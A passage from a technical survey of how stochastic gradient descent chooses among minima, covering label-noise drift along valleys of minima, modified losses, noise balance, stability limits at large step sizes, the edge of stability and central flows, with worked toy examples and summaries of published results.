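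Reducing the step size η has opposite effects on selection by a stationary distribution and selection by freezing. When the noise is proportional to the Hessian, the stationary preference for the wider, flatter valley becomes stronger as η shrinks. But a real run with small η freezes into one valley early, when the valleys still differ little, and does not have time to switch later. Unlike a stationary distribution, the outcome depends on the path of training and on when the noise was strong. Lowering the step size after freezing reduces the jitter but leaves the run in the same valley.

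The network experiments are consistent with this account but do not establish it. Raising η/B by using larger steps or smaller batches also makes more sharp minima unstable, so the grid cannot separate delayed freezing from instability. A change of endpoint also does not prove that SGD crossed a barrier. Yang and colleagues found barriers on paths between the solutions of independent runs, but successive checkpoints of one run could lie along a connected valley floor, in which case noiseless descent from each would end at a different point of the same valley.

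## Slow movement along connected sets of minima

If minima form a connected curve or surface, SGD can reach a flatter one without crossing a barrier. Noise that persists at the minima makes the iterates drift along this curve or surface over about 1/η² steps. The drift lowers the trace of the Hessian under the simplest kind of label noise, but it can lower a different quantity under other noise, and in one exactly solved model the drift leads to sharper minima.

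### Two parameters and a noisy target

For example, a model with two parameters, u and v, whose product should equal 1 has the loss L = ½(uv − 1)². This loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. At these minima the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it, so its trace equals its largest eigenvalue. The flattest minima are u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, where the trace is 2. At u = 3 and v = 1/3, the trace is about 9.1.

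Now add label noise: at every step, SGD sees the target 1 plus a fresh random error with mean zero. Write r for the residual, which is uv minus the noisy target. The gradient of ½r² is (rv, ru), so one step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. When we square both and subtract, the terms with 2ηruv cancel, and the step multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by

1 − η²r².

This identity is exact. Positive and negative residuals of the same size reduce the imbalance equally, so their effects do not cancel. On the curve, the trace is √((u² − v²)² + 4), so it falls as the imbalance shrinks.

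With η = 0.1 and a residual standard deviation of 0.5, the imbalance shrinks by 0.25 per cent per step on average and halves in about 277 steps. Starting from u = 3, the typical course is:

| Steps | u² − v² | u | v | Trace of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.89 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 9.11 |
| 277 | 4.44 | 2.16 | 0.46 | 4.87 |
| 554 | 2.22 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 2.99 |
| 1,108 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 2.08 |
| 2,216 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

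Halving the step size makes all of this take four times as long, which is the 1/η² time scale.

Without label noise, the residual goes to zero and the movement stops. If SGD starts at u = 3 and v = 0, the first three residuals are −1, −0.1 and about −0.009. The imbalance falls from 9 to 8.91 and stays there, so the run ends at a minimum with a trace of about 9.1, even though much flatter minima lie on the same curve. In general, the total reduction in imbalance depends on the sum of the squared residuals over the run, so a model that takes longer to fit its data drifts further.

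### The drift in a general valley

The same thing happens in any valley whose walls change steepness along its length. The third derivatives of the loss, which only shift the mean of the iterates slightly around an isolated minimum, produce here an average gradient along the valley floor of

½ ∇tr(H(x)S),

where S is the covariance of the iterates across the valley, held fixed while we differentiate. Nothing pushes back along the floor, so the small steps add up.

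The covariance equation HS + SH = ηC tells us what the drift lowers. For label noise of variance σ² on a model with one output, the noise covariance at a minimum that fits the true targets is exactly C = (σ²/B)H. The deviations then have variance ησ²/(2B) in every direction across the valley, and the average movement per step is

−(η²σ²/(4B)) ∇tr H,

taken along the floor. For the product uv with B = 1, this reduces the imbalance by a fraction η²σ² per step, in agreement with the exact identity at small η.

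If the noise instead has variance σ² in every direction, then S = (ησ²/2)H⁻¹ across the valley, and the drift is −(η²σ²/4) times the gradient of log det H⊥, where H⊥ is the Hessian restricted to the directions across the valley. The drift therefore lowers the sum of the logarithms of the positive curvatures, and halving a small curvature reduces this sum by as much as halving a large one.

| Noise at the minima | Spread across the valley | What the drift lowers | Random motion along the valley |
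|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise, one output | Equal in all directions | Trace of H | None in the limit of small η |
| Uniform | Wider where curvature is low | Log-determinant of H⊥ | Yes, as large as the drift |
| Minibatch noise when every example fits | None | Nothing | None |

Label noise has no component along the valley floor, so when η is small, the iterates move along it only by drift. Uniform noise also pushes the iterates directly along the floor, and over 1/η² steps these random pushes move them as far as the drift does. Under uniform noise, the iterates are therefore more likely to be in flat places, but they do not move steadily towards them.

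In the uv example, the preference under uniform noise is too weak to keep the iterates balanced. The average imbalance, u² − v², barely changes, while its variance grows by about 4η²σ²(u² + v²) per step. For runs that start at u = v = 1 with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the imbalance exceeds 2 after 277 steps. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) reports the same contrast in simulations of a similar model. The imbalance decayed to zero under SGD with noisy labels and diverged under gradient descent with uniform noise.

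### The drift theorems

This calculation holds the point on the valley floor fixed, but the curvatures and the noise change as the iterates move along the valley. Proving that the drift continues for 1/η² steps is therefore harder than calculating its initial direction.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a local version for squared error with fresh label noise. Their regulariser is the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output, which is proportional to the trace of the Hessian at a minimum that fits every example. If this regulariser has a slope along the manifold, then after η^(−1.6) steps SGD has moved a distance of order η^0.4 and lowered the regulariser by the same order. If there is no slope, SGD stays within a distance of order η^0.44 of where it started. Ignoring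 constant factors, these distances are 0.16 and 0.13 at η = 0.01. Since both vanish as η goes to zero, the theorem establishes the direction of the drift but doesn't show that SGD ever moves far.

Their experiments ran for much longer. In one, they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. Test error then fell to zero with label noise, on a time scale proportional to 1/η², but stayed high without it. In another, they fitted a network with two trainable layers to 12 points in the plane. Runs with label noise from ten random starts gave similar curves, which were simpler than those fitted without label noise, where the result varied with the starting weights. The effect disappears when only one layer is trainable, because the output is linear in the parameters and the trace of H is the same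 at every solution.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, chained many local analyses together. They showed that label noise SGD, started near a global minimum, comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B and

R = −(1/(2η)) tr log(I − ηH/2).

For small η, R is a quarter of the trace of H. The theorem also covers large fixed step sizes, up to a margin below 2 divided by an upper bound on the largest curvature. At these step sizes, R penalises high curvatures more than proportionally. A small increase in a curvature h raises R by 1/(1 − ηh/2) times as much as it would raise a quarter of the trace. This factor is 2 at ηh = 1 and 10 at ηh = 1.8, so the largest eigenvalue dominates R near the stability limit.

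In the uv example, the extra factor arises because the residual contains both the label noise and the fluctuations of uv around 1, which are larger where the valley is steep. Linearising around the curve gives a residual variance of σ²/(1 − ηh/2), where h = u² + v², and the imbalance shrinks at a rate proportional to this variance. At η = 0.1, the factor 1/(1 − ηh/2) is 1.84 at the sharp starting point in the table above and 1.11 at the flattest minimum.

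The theorem guarantees only that SGD passes near a stationary point within a polynomial number of steps. This point need not be the flattest minimum, and SGD might not stay there. Damian and colleagues also found that for general noise, SGD may not lower any fixed quantity, because the weights on the different curvatures change from place to place. They constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

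They tested their account on ResNet18 with the CIFAR-10 images. They produced two networks with perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy, 76 and 48 per cent, and continued training them with a fifth of the labels flipped at random at each step. The trace of the Hessian fell and test accuracy rose for both networks. The first reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD, and the second came within one percentage point of it. However, flipping labels also changes the average loss. With two classes, the new optimum gives the correct label a probability of 80 per cent, so the gradient of this loss is large at first for a network that is nearly certain of its labels. Some of the movement may therefore be ordinary gradient descent rather than the slow drift.

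Li and colleagues obtained the complete limit for small η. For each point x near the manifold, let Φ(x) be the minimum that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps would reach from there. Moving downhill does not change Φ(x), so following Φ(x) instead of x removes the fast motion across the valley and keeps the slow motion along it. They proved that after T/η² steps the distribution of SGD converges, as η → 0, to that of a diffusion Y(T) on the manifold. The noise may have any covariance. For label noise with C = cH, the diffusion has no random part and becomes

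dY/dt = −¼ ∇tr(cH(Y)),

again with the gradient taken along the manifold. For uniform noise, Y combines Brownian motion on the manifold with a drift towards a lower log-determinant. (Their corollary for this case prints a factor of ½, but their general theorem gives ¼. Only ¼ agrees with Hwang's density for the Gibbs distribution on a manifold of minima.)

The theorem requires a smooth manifold on which the number of positive curvatures is constant, so it does not cover the crossing branches that Larsson studied. The limiting diffusion must also stay in the region from which gradient descent reaches the manifold. The theorem describes the limit as η goes to 0 and does not give how small η has to be for the limit to be a good approximation for a particular network.

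### Finding sparse solutions

For one family of models the drift provably improves predictions. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d inputs and the weight of input j is uⱼ² − vⱼ². Only κ of the true weights are non-zero, and there are far fewer examples than inputs, so a great many solutions fit the data. If the inputs are ±1, the trace of the Hessian at these solutions is

4 Σⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

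For a given weight, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two parameters is zero, and it then equals the absolute value of the weight. The flattest solution is therefore the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and minimizing this sum is a standard way to find a sparse solution.

Li and colleagues proved that label noise SGD recovers the true weights from on the order of κ log d examples, from almost any starting point, if η is small enough and the run is long enough. Gradient descent from very large initial weights behaves like a linear model, and they proved that such a model's expected error is at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true weight vector. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, that is 90 per cent of the squared length. HaoChen and colleagues had earlier proved recovery for a version with positive weights only, but their proof required on the order of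 κ² examples and a step size that changed in three phases.

Both recovery results rely on added label noise. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) studied closely related models without it in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, using a fresh example at every step and a step size that does not shrink towards zero. When the number of inputs is large, the expected loss and the scaled trace of the Hessian follow predictable curves. In their simulations, some step sizes made the loss rise sharply while the trace fell substantially. They also proved that, for small enough constant step sizes, the loss of a diffusion that approximates SGD converges to zero exponentially fast with high probability. The trace can therefore fall substantially while the model is still fitting, but the noise that changes it fades as the loss approaches zero.

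Label noise can be built into the data set instead of drawn afresh at every step. Blanc and colleagues point out that randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount from the targets is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set with two copies of every example, one with the higher target and one with the lower. No model can fit both copies, so the residuals persist. If the data contain only one noisy copy of each example and the network fits them all exactly, the noise and the drift both disappear.

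### A modified loss

A different calculation leads to a similar penalty on sharp minima without assuming that the iterates have reached a stationary distribution. It finds the loss that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, would have to follow to end up where the real algorithm does.

For full-batch descent, Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used the same corrected loss as the more accurate diffusion for SGD,

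L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −η∇L. Gradient flow on L for a time η moves them by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, up to terms of order η³. The second term arises because the gradient changes along the way, and the extra penalty cancels it. In the uv example the penalty equals (η/2)(u² + v²)L, so gradient descent with larger steps moves towards more balanced minima. But the penalty is zero at every minimum, so it has no further effect once the iterates reach the curve.

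Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended this to SGD that uses every example once per epoch. Let the epoch have m minibatches, with gradients gⱼ and Hessians Hⱼ at the starting point. To second order in η, the epoch moves the parameters by

−mη∇L + η² Σ Hⱼgₖ,

where the sum runs over pairs in which minibatch k comes before minibatch j. Any order of the minibatches is as likely as its reverse, so on average this sum is half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k. Gradient flow for the same time gives half the sum over all pairs, including j = k. The missing terms correspond to a penalty, and the mean iterate follows gradient flow on

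L + (η/4) E‖g‖²,

where g is a random minibatch gradient. Its mean square is ‖∇L‖² + tr C, so the new part compared with full-batch descent is (η/4) tr C. This is also the average excess loss of the iterates around a quadratic minimum. For label noise with C = (σ²/B)H it becomes (ησ²/(4B)) tr H, which is the penalty of Damian and colleagues at small η.

The agreement does not extend to uniform noise. Such noise has the same tr C everywhere, so the modified loss predicts no drift, while the theorem of Li and colleagues gives a drift towards a lower log-determinant. The two analyses cover different situations. Smith and colleagues average over the order of fixed minibatches within one epoch and require mη to be small, which they call an extreme approximation. But with 50,000 examples, B = 128 and η = 0.1, mη is about 39. Their result also describes the mean over many runs, not the path of any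 one run. If a network can fit all its training data, the modified loss has the same global minima as L, so it does not favour one perfect fit over another.

### Noise balance

Rescaling symmetries are a more reliable guide to SGD's long-run behavior. In many networks, one can multiply one group of weights u by a number and divide another group w by the same number without changing the loss on any example. Each unit in a ReLU network, where a unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, has such a symmetry between its incoming and outgoing weights. Ziyin and colleagues used the diffusion approximation to show that the random terms in the evolution of ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² cancel exactly. In the long run, this difference settles where the total gradient noise is equal in u and w.

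For two single parameters, the imbalance decays exponentially at a rate proportional to η/B, which generalises the uv example. For larger groups of weights, equal noise does not imply equal norms. In an experiment with a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden units and 20 noisy outputs, the noise terms of the two layers balanced closely during training, but their norms became only roughly equal.

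Noise balance and the modified loss give the same point along a rescaling direction. Multiplying u by a and dividing w by a divides the noise variance in u by a² and multiplies the variance in w by a². The sum of these variances is smallest when they are equal. So along these directions, SGD moves toward the point with the least gradient noise, tr C, even though the modified loss is not correct in general. Whether that point is a flat minimum depends on how tr C relates to tr H.

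### When less gradient noise means a sharper minimum

Xu and colleagues worked this out for their network of D linear layers by finding the minima of the modified loss as η → 0. The targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise with covariance Σ. When the noise is independent across outputs, tr C weights each output's sensitivity to the parameters by its noise variance, while tr H weights all outputs equally. SGD can therefore reduce its gradient noise by making the noisy outputs less sensitive, even if the less noisy ones become much more sensitive.

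A network with two layers, two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to see this. Each output should equal the corresponding input, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. Let hidden unit i receive input i with weight vᵢ and feed output i with weight uᵢ, with uᵢvᵢ = 1 and all other weights at zero. The trace of the Hessian is

2(u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂²),

which is smallest, at 8, when all four weights are 1. Now let the noise have standard deviation 1 in the first output and s in the second. The noise reaching the incoming weights of unit 2 comes only from the quiet second output and has total variance 2s²u₂². The outgoing weights of the same unit include a weight to the noisy first output, whose value is zero but whose gradient is not. Their total noise variance is (1 + s²)v₂². Balancing the two requires u₂ to be large when s is small:

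| s | u₂ | v₂ | Trace of H | Relative to the flattest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 18.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 8.4 | 0.12 | 146 | 18 |

For s = 0.01, the preferred minimum has only about 29 per cent less gradient noise than the flattest one, but its trace is 18 times as large.

The general theorem gives the trace in closed form. All minima of the modified loss have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so the final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights. Whether sharpness rises or falls during training depends on whether it starts below or above this final value, so the direction of change is poor evidence of a preference. The scale of the targets can also affect the direction, because larger targets need a larger final trace, while standard random initialisation gives the same initial trace whatever the targets are.

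Let κ(Σ) be the noise condition number, the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. Xu and colleagues proved that the trace lies between

c₁D√κ(Σ) and c₂Dκ(Σ),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the data and the target function. In the two-layer example κ(Σ) is 1/s² and the trace grows like 1/s, in line with the lower bound. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian obeys bounds of the same form if the noise, the inputs and the target function have aligned principal axes. The trace is as small as possible only for isotropic noise, where κ(Σ) = 1.

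This doesn't contradict the label-noise theorems, which assume a single output and the same noise variance for every example, making C proportional to H. A single-output model would probably have a similar problem if some examples had much noisier targets than others, because C would then weight those examples more heavily than H does.

### Tests of the sharpening effect

Full-batch gradient descent can also raise the curvature during training, for reasons unrelated to minibatch noise. To test which was responsible, Xu and colleagues trained a linear network with unequal label noise, waited until its trace was climbing, and switched to full-batch descent. The trace stopped climbing. This is good evidence that minibatch noise caused the climb, since a climb caused by ordinary descent on the same loss would have continued after the switch. The test alone does not show that SGD was minimising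 tr C rather than some related quantity, but in the linear experiments with isotropic noise, the trace did settle at the predicted minimum.

They then compared equal and unequal label noise in nonlinear networks, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a recurrent network, and a small transformer with two attention heads. In most of these tests, a student network with 4 hidden units learned from a teacher with 100. They also trained a ReLU network on MNIST with label noise whose standard deviation was either 10 for all ten classes or 10 for five classes and 1 for the rest. Unequal noise led to a larger trace throughout, for both squared error and cross-entropy. The trace rose with the condition number and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to runs that were too short to reach the sharpest minima.

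The comparisons changed the total noise as well as its balance, because the runs with unequal noise had lower noise in some outputs and unchanged noise in the others. In the linear theory only the ratio matters, but in a nonlinear network at a finite step size, stronger noise might keep the solution flatter by itself. A third group of runs with low noise in every output would have separated the two effects. The small students also cannot reproduce their teachers exactly, so their residuals contain fitting errors as well as label noise.

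Xu and colleagues suggest that the mechanism could contribute to sharpening in language models, because some words are easier to predict from context than others. That seems plausible, but they tested only small transformers on synthetic data. They also acknowledge that their theory describes where training ends but not how it gets there, and includes only the leading effect of the step size. The modified loss assumes fairly stable training, so it cannot explain what happens when the curvature approaches the stability limit. They note that very large step sizes might strongly suppress the tendency towards sharper minima.

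## Which minima are stable at large step sizes

Some minima are too sharp for SGD to stay at, because each step overshoots by more than the last. This argument does not require η to be small, and part of the effect occurs without gradient noise.

However, instability only sets an upper limit on sharpness. It leads SGD to a flatter minimum only if training would otherwise have exceeded that limit. This often happens in neural networks, because curvature tends to rise during training.

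### The limit for full-batch descent

Full-batch gradient descent multiplies a deviation from a minimum by 1 − ηh at each step along a direction of curvature h, so it can settle there only if every curvature is below 2/η. Stability therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At η = 0.1, every curvature must be below 20, but any number of them can equal 19.

### When curvature differs between examples

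Minibatches make the condition stricter. Suppose a model with one parameter fits every example exactly, so that all examples have their minimum at x = 0, and the loss of example i is ½aᵢx². A minibatch step multiplies x by 1 − ηa, where a is the average curvature in the minibatch. If the aᵢ have mean h and variance s², then a has mean h and variance s²/B, and one step multiplies the average of x² by

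(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B.

This is at most 1 if

h² + s²/B ≤ 2h/η.

If each example's curvature is 0 or 20 with equal probability, the mean curvature is h = 10 and the variance is s² = 100. Full-batch descent converges for η below 0.2, but SGD with B = 1 needs η below 0.1. At η = 0.15, full-batch descent halves the distance to the minimum at every step. SGD leaves x unchanged when it draws an example with curvature 0 and doubles the distance when it draws one with curvature 20, so it can never get closer.

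Larger batches quickly remove most of the difference. In this example the limit on η is 0.2/(1 + 1/B), which is 0.16 for B = 4 and 0.19 for B = 16. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) similarly finds that, for general models, smaller batches can only lower the threshold, and that at moderate batch sizes it is already very close to the full-batch one. The batch size needed to get that close depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread across examples. If one example in 100 has curvature 100 and the rest have none, the average curvature is 1, so full-batch descent is stable up to η = 2, but SGD needs η below 0.02 for B = 1 and below about 0.28 for B = 16.

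*How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) introduced this analysis and called s the non-uniformity. The condition is equivalent to (h − 1/η)² + s²/B ≤ 1/η², so s cannot exceed √B/η. The paper's toy example has two minima, both with average curvature 2. At the first, both training examples have curvature 2, and at the second, they have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8. (The paper's explanation gives half these values, but its value of 1.8 for s matches the curvatures given here.) With η = 0.7, full-batch descent converges to whichever minimum it starts near. SGD always left the second minimum and settled at the first.

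They then trained small networks on about 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, full-batch descent found minima with s around 350, while SGD with B = 4, where the limit is 200, found minima with s around 100. In another test, they started SGD from a minimum with s = 51.7 that full-batch descent had found, using η = 0.1 for both. SGD left the minimum with batch sizes of 1 and 4, where the limits are 10 and 20, but stayed with a batch size of 100, where the limit is 100.

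Limiting s does not by itself limit sharpness. In their networks, s was roughly proportional to the largest eigenvalue, so SGD solutions with low s were also flatter, but the theory did not explain this proportionality.

### A limit on total curvature

With squared error, at a minimum that fits every example, the Hessian of example i's loss is ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, where fᵢ is the model's output on that example. All of an example's curvature lies in one direction, so the average loss can look flat merely because different examples are steep in different directions.

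Suppose the output gradients of n examples are perpendicular and have the same squared length a. The average Hessian then has n curvatures of a/n, and its trace is a. For full-batch descent, stability only requires a/n < 2/η. Each step of SGD with B = 1 uses the full curvature a of a single example, so stability requires a < 2/η. With 1,000 examples and η = 0.1, full-batch descent can converge to minima with a trace below 20,000, and SGD to minima with a trace below 20.

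*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that a minimum of this kind can be stable in mean square only if tr H ≤ 2/η. For B = 1 one can see this by starting with deviations of variance 1 in every direction. One step changes their average squared length by

−2η tr H + η² × (average of |∇fᵢ|⁴).

The average of |∇fᵢ|⁴ is at least (tr H)², so the change is positive if tr H exceeds 2/η. The limit on tr H must be higher for larger batches. In the perpendicular example, it is 2B/η for minibatches of B different examples.

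The 2022 analysis by Wu, Wang and Su covers any batch size. Their growth factor for the average loss, η²μ₀‖H‖²/B, must be at most 1 at a stable minimum. With μ₀ again measuring how well the noise aligns with the curvature, this gives a bound on the Frobenius norm of the Hessian:

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀).

With η = 0.1, B = 64 and μ₀ = 1, the bound is 80. Even without noise, a minimum is unstable if any single curvature exceeds the full-batch limit of 20, so the bound adds a limit on how many curvatures can be large at once. At most 16 of them can equal 20, or B/4 for batch size B.

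The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, because the noise acts mainly in the steep directions. If noise of the same total variance acted equally in all d directions, the same argument would give only tr H ≤ √(dB)/η, which is 80,000 for a million parameters. In Wu, Wang and Su's experiments, the Frobenius norm hardly changed as they made the models larger, while the trace grew considerably. The bound was fairly tight for two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, and tighter at small batch sizes than at large ones, where the part of the update that their proof ignores matters more.

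### Stable on average or stable in almost every run

All the minibatch conditions so far concern an average over runs, which a few extreme runs can dominate. Suppose each minibatch has curvature 5 or 25 with equal probability, and η = 0.1. Each step then multiplies x by 0.5 or −1.5. The average of x² grows by 25 per cent per step, so the minimum is unstable in mean square. But one step of each kind multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.75, and the two are about equally common in a long run, so almost every run converges.

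What decides the fate of a typical run is the average logarithm of the factor,

E log |1 − ηa|.

This is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the distance. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proved that with one parameter, SGD converges in probability exactly when this exponent is negative. Stability in mean square implies convergence in probability, but not the other way round.

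The weaker kind of stability still allows large excursions. In the example with factors 0.5 and −1.5, the average distance stays constant, so the chance that a run ever gets 100 times as far from the minimum as it started is at most 1 per cent. In a real network, such an excursion could carry the run to another minimum.

*Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) extends the criterion to models with many parameters. Its exponent is the growth rate of a long random product of the matrices I − η∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, restricted to directions in which the loss curves. If the exponent is negative at a minimum, SGD has a positive probability of converging to that minimum or to one arbitrarily close to it. If it is positive, SGD has zero probability of converging to any minimum in some neighbourhood of that point. The proof covers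 models with a single output, batch size B = 1 and minima that fit the data exactly, under mild conditions on the gradients. It does not cover classification with cross-entropy, where the loss never reaches zero.

The theorem identifies which minima SGD can reach, but not how likely it is to reach each one. The exponent is also hard to calculate for a large network. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes using it for anything beyond local stability as highly non-trivial.

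### Convergence to a local maximum

The difference between averages and typical runs is greatest at points that are not minima at all. Let the curvatures be +10 and −12 with equal odds. The average is −1, so x = 0 is a local maximum of the loss. At η = 0.08, full-batch descent moves away from it by 8 per cent per step. SGD multiplies x by 0.2 or 1.96, and since 0.2 × 1.96 = 0.392, a typical run gets closer by about 37 per cent per step. After 100 steps:

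| Quantity | Change over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Average of x | multiplied by about 2,200 |
| Average of x² | multiplied by about 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Distance in a typical run | multiplied by about 10⁻²⁰ |

SGD therefore converges to the maximum with probability 1, although both averages grow without bound. The same happens for every η between 1/60 and about 0.138. SGD escapes with smaller steps, as full-batch descent does, and diverges with larger ones.

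Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) studied cases of this kind in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. In one simulation they added a fourth-order term that created two minima. No run ended at either minimum, though many started nearby. They also trained a network with one hidden unit and two weights on a single input whose target was randomly −1 or 2. With η = 0.001 the runs reached the global minima, but with η = 0.1 all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle point where both weights are zero.

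These results require the gradient noise to vanish at the point, since persistent noise would keep pushing the iterates off it. The noise can vanish at saddle points that come from symmetries, such as those where two hidden units have identical weights. For small steps, the 2023 paper by Ziyin and colleagues gives the approximate condition η > −2E[a]/E[a²] for a saddle to attract SGD. In the example above, this threshold is 0.0164, close to the exact value of 1/60.

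The 2021 paper also constructs a loss with two kinds of minima on which SGD can converge only to the sharper kind, as measured by the trace, because the noise vanishes there but persists at the flatter minima. The sharper minima also have lower loss, which weakens the example, but it still shows that noise at a flat minimum can keep SGD from staying there. Ziyin and colleagues describe all their constructions as toy examples far from practice.

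### Why training reaches the limit

A ceiling on sharpness would hardly matter if training stayed well below it. Wu, Ma and E found that full-batch descent often ends just under the limit. The average largest eigenvalues at the end of training were:

| Step size η | Limit 2/η | Network on FashionMNIST | Network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
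| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Much flatter minima exist, but descent reached them only with larger steps. On FashionMNIST at η = 0.01, the sharpness stayed far below the ceiling of 200, so the ceiling had no visible effect on that run.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others reported that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, typically rises during training until it reaches 2/η. They called this rise progressive sharpening. The sharpness then hovers around 2/η while the loss keeps falling over the long run, though no longer at every step, a regime they named the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical case, a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 2/η = 200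 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature, the loss rose, and the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, which let the oscillation die down before the cycle started again.

Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It also occurs without minibatch noise, so it differs from the sharpening that uneven label noise can cause.

The drop in sharpness is better understood. Let S be the largest eigenvalue and u its eigenvector. At a distance x along u from the centre of the oscillation, the gradient is approximately

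∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The second term changes sign as the iterates jump from side to side, so it averages out. The third term does not average out, and it pushes the weights towards lower S. The same force moves SGD along a valley under label noise, but here the oscillation takes the place of the noise.

The loss ½(uv − 1)², where u and v are again the two parameters and the sharpness at a minimum is u² + v², shows that a large step size can move descent to a flatter minimum, but not necessarily to the flattest. Suppose full-batch descent starts at u = 3 and v = 0.367, near a minimum of sharpness 9.1. With η = 0.2 the sharpness limit is 10, and descent converges to a minimum about as sharp. With η = 0.25 the limit is 8, so the error uv − 1 changes sign at each step and grows in size from 0.1 to almost 0.9 within 11 steps. Meanwhile the two parameters become more balanced, the sharpness falls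 and the oscillation dies out. Descent settles at a sharpness of about 6.7, although the flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2, because the iterates stop moving towards flatter minima once they stop oscillating.

### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues turned this mechanism into an equation for the smoothed path of gradient descent, which they call the central flow. With one eigenvalue at the limit it is

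dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where w is the smoothed weight vector and σ² is the variance of the oscillation. They do not derive σ² from the details of the oscillation. They choose the one value that keeps S at 2/η:

σ² = −2 ∇S·∇L / |∇S|².

Substituting this value removes the component of ∇L along ∇S, so the weights follow the steepest descent that leaves the sharpness unchanged. The sharpness penalty is just strong enough to cancel progressive sharpening. If descending the loss starts to lead towards flatter regions, the oscillation dies out and ordinary gradient flow resumes. So at the edge of stability, gradient descent reduces the loss subject to a constraint on sharpness, rather than minimising sharpness itself.

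In experiments on several kinds of network, the central flow stayed close to the real weights over long runs, while ordinary gradient flow moved away from them. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations. Its derivation was heuristic, but *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the same flow as a formal limit of gradient descent in very sharp valleys.

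The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it omits the initial overshoot. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the size of the oscillation with its own equation, so the oscillation lags behind the sharpness. This lag reproduces the overshoot and the damped cycles that follow. *Rod Flow* (2026) is another continuous-time model of the same regime, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) connects it with the central flow. These models all describe full-batch descent. Cohen and colleagues leave a version for SGD as an open question.

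### The edge of stability for minibatches

Under SGD the largest eigenvalue usually stops rising well below 2/η, and it stops lower for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a quantity that does settle at 2/η. They found one in Batch Sharpness, defined as

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²],

where g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the same random minibatch. It is the curvature that a step meets on the loss of its own minibatch. At 2/η, a step on average no longer lowers the loss on the minibatch that produced it, if that loss is roughly quadratic.

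Across many step sizes and batch sizes, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet, all trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. The largest eigenvalue stopped rising at the same time. Experiments that changed η or B during training support the view that Batch Sharpness sets the limit. Raising η or reducing B after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η made the loss spike, and the largest eigenvalue then settled at a lower value. That eigenvalue had been below both the old and the new 2/η, so the full-batch limit cannot explain the spike.

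The theory behind this is less secure. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that the average squared gradient grows exponentially once Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by a margin proportional to η. This cannot hold in general. With curvatures of 5 and 25 and η = 0.09, Batch Sharpness is 24.2, which is above the limit of 22.2, yet the average of x², and with it the average squared gradient, falls by about 7 per cent per step. Multiplying the curvatures by a large enough number and dividing η by the same number makes the excess larger than any such margin without changing the motion. The evidence that Batch Sharpness settles near 2/η in real networks is therefore empirical, and so far comes from image classification with plain SGD.

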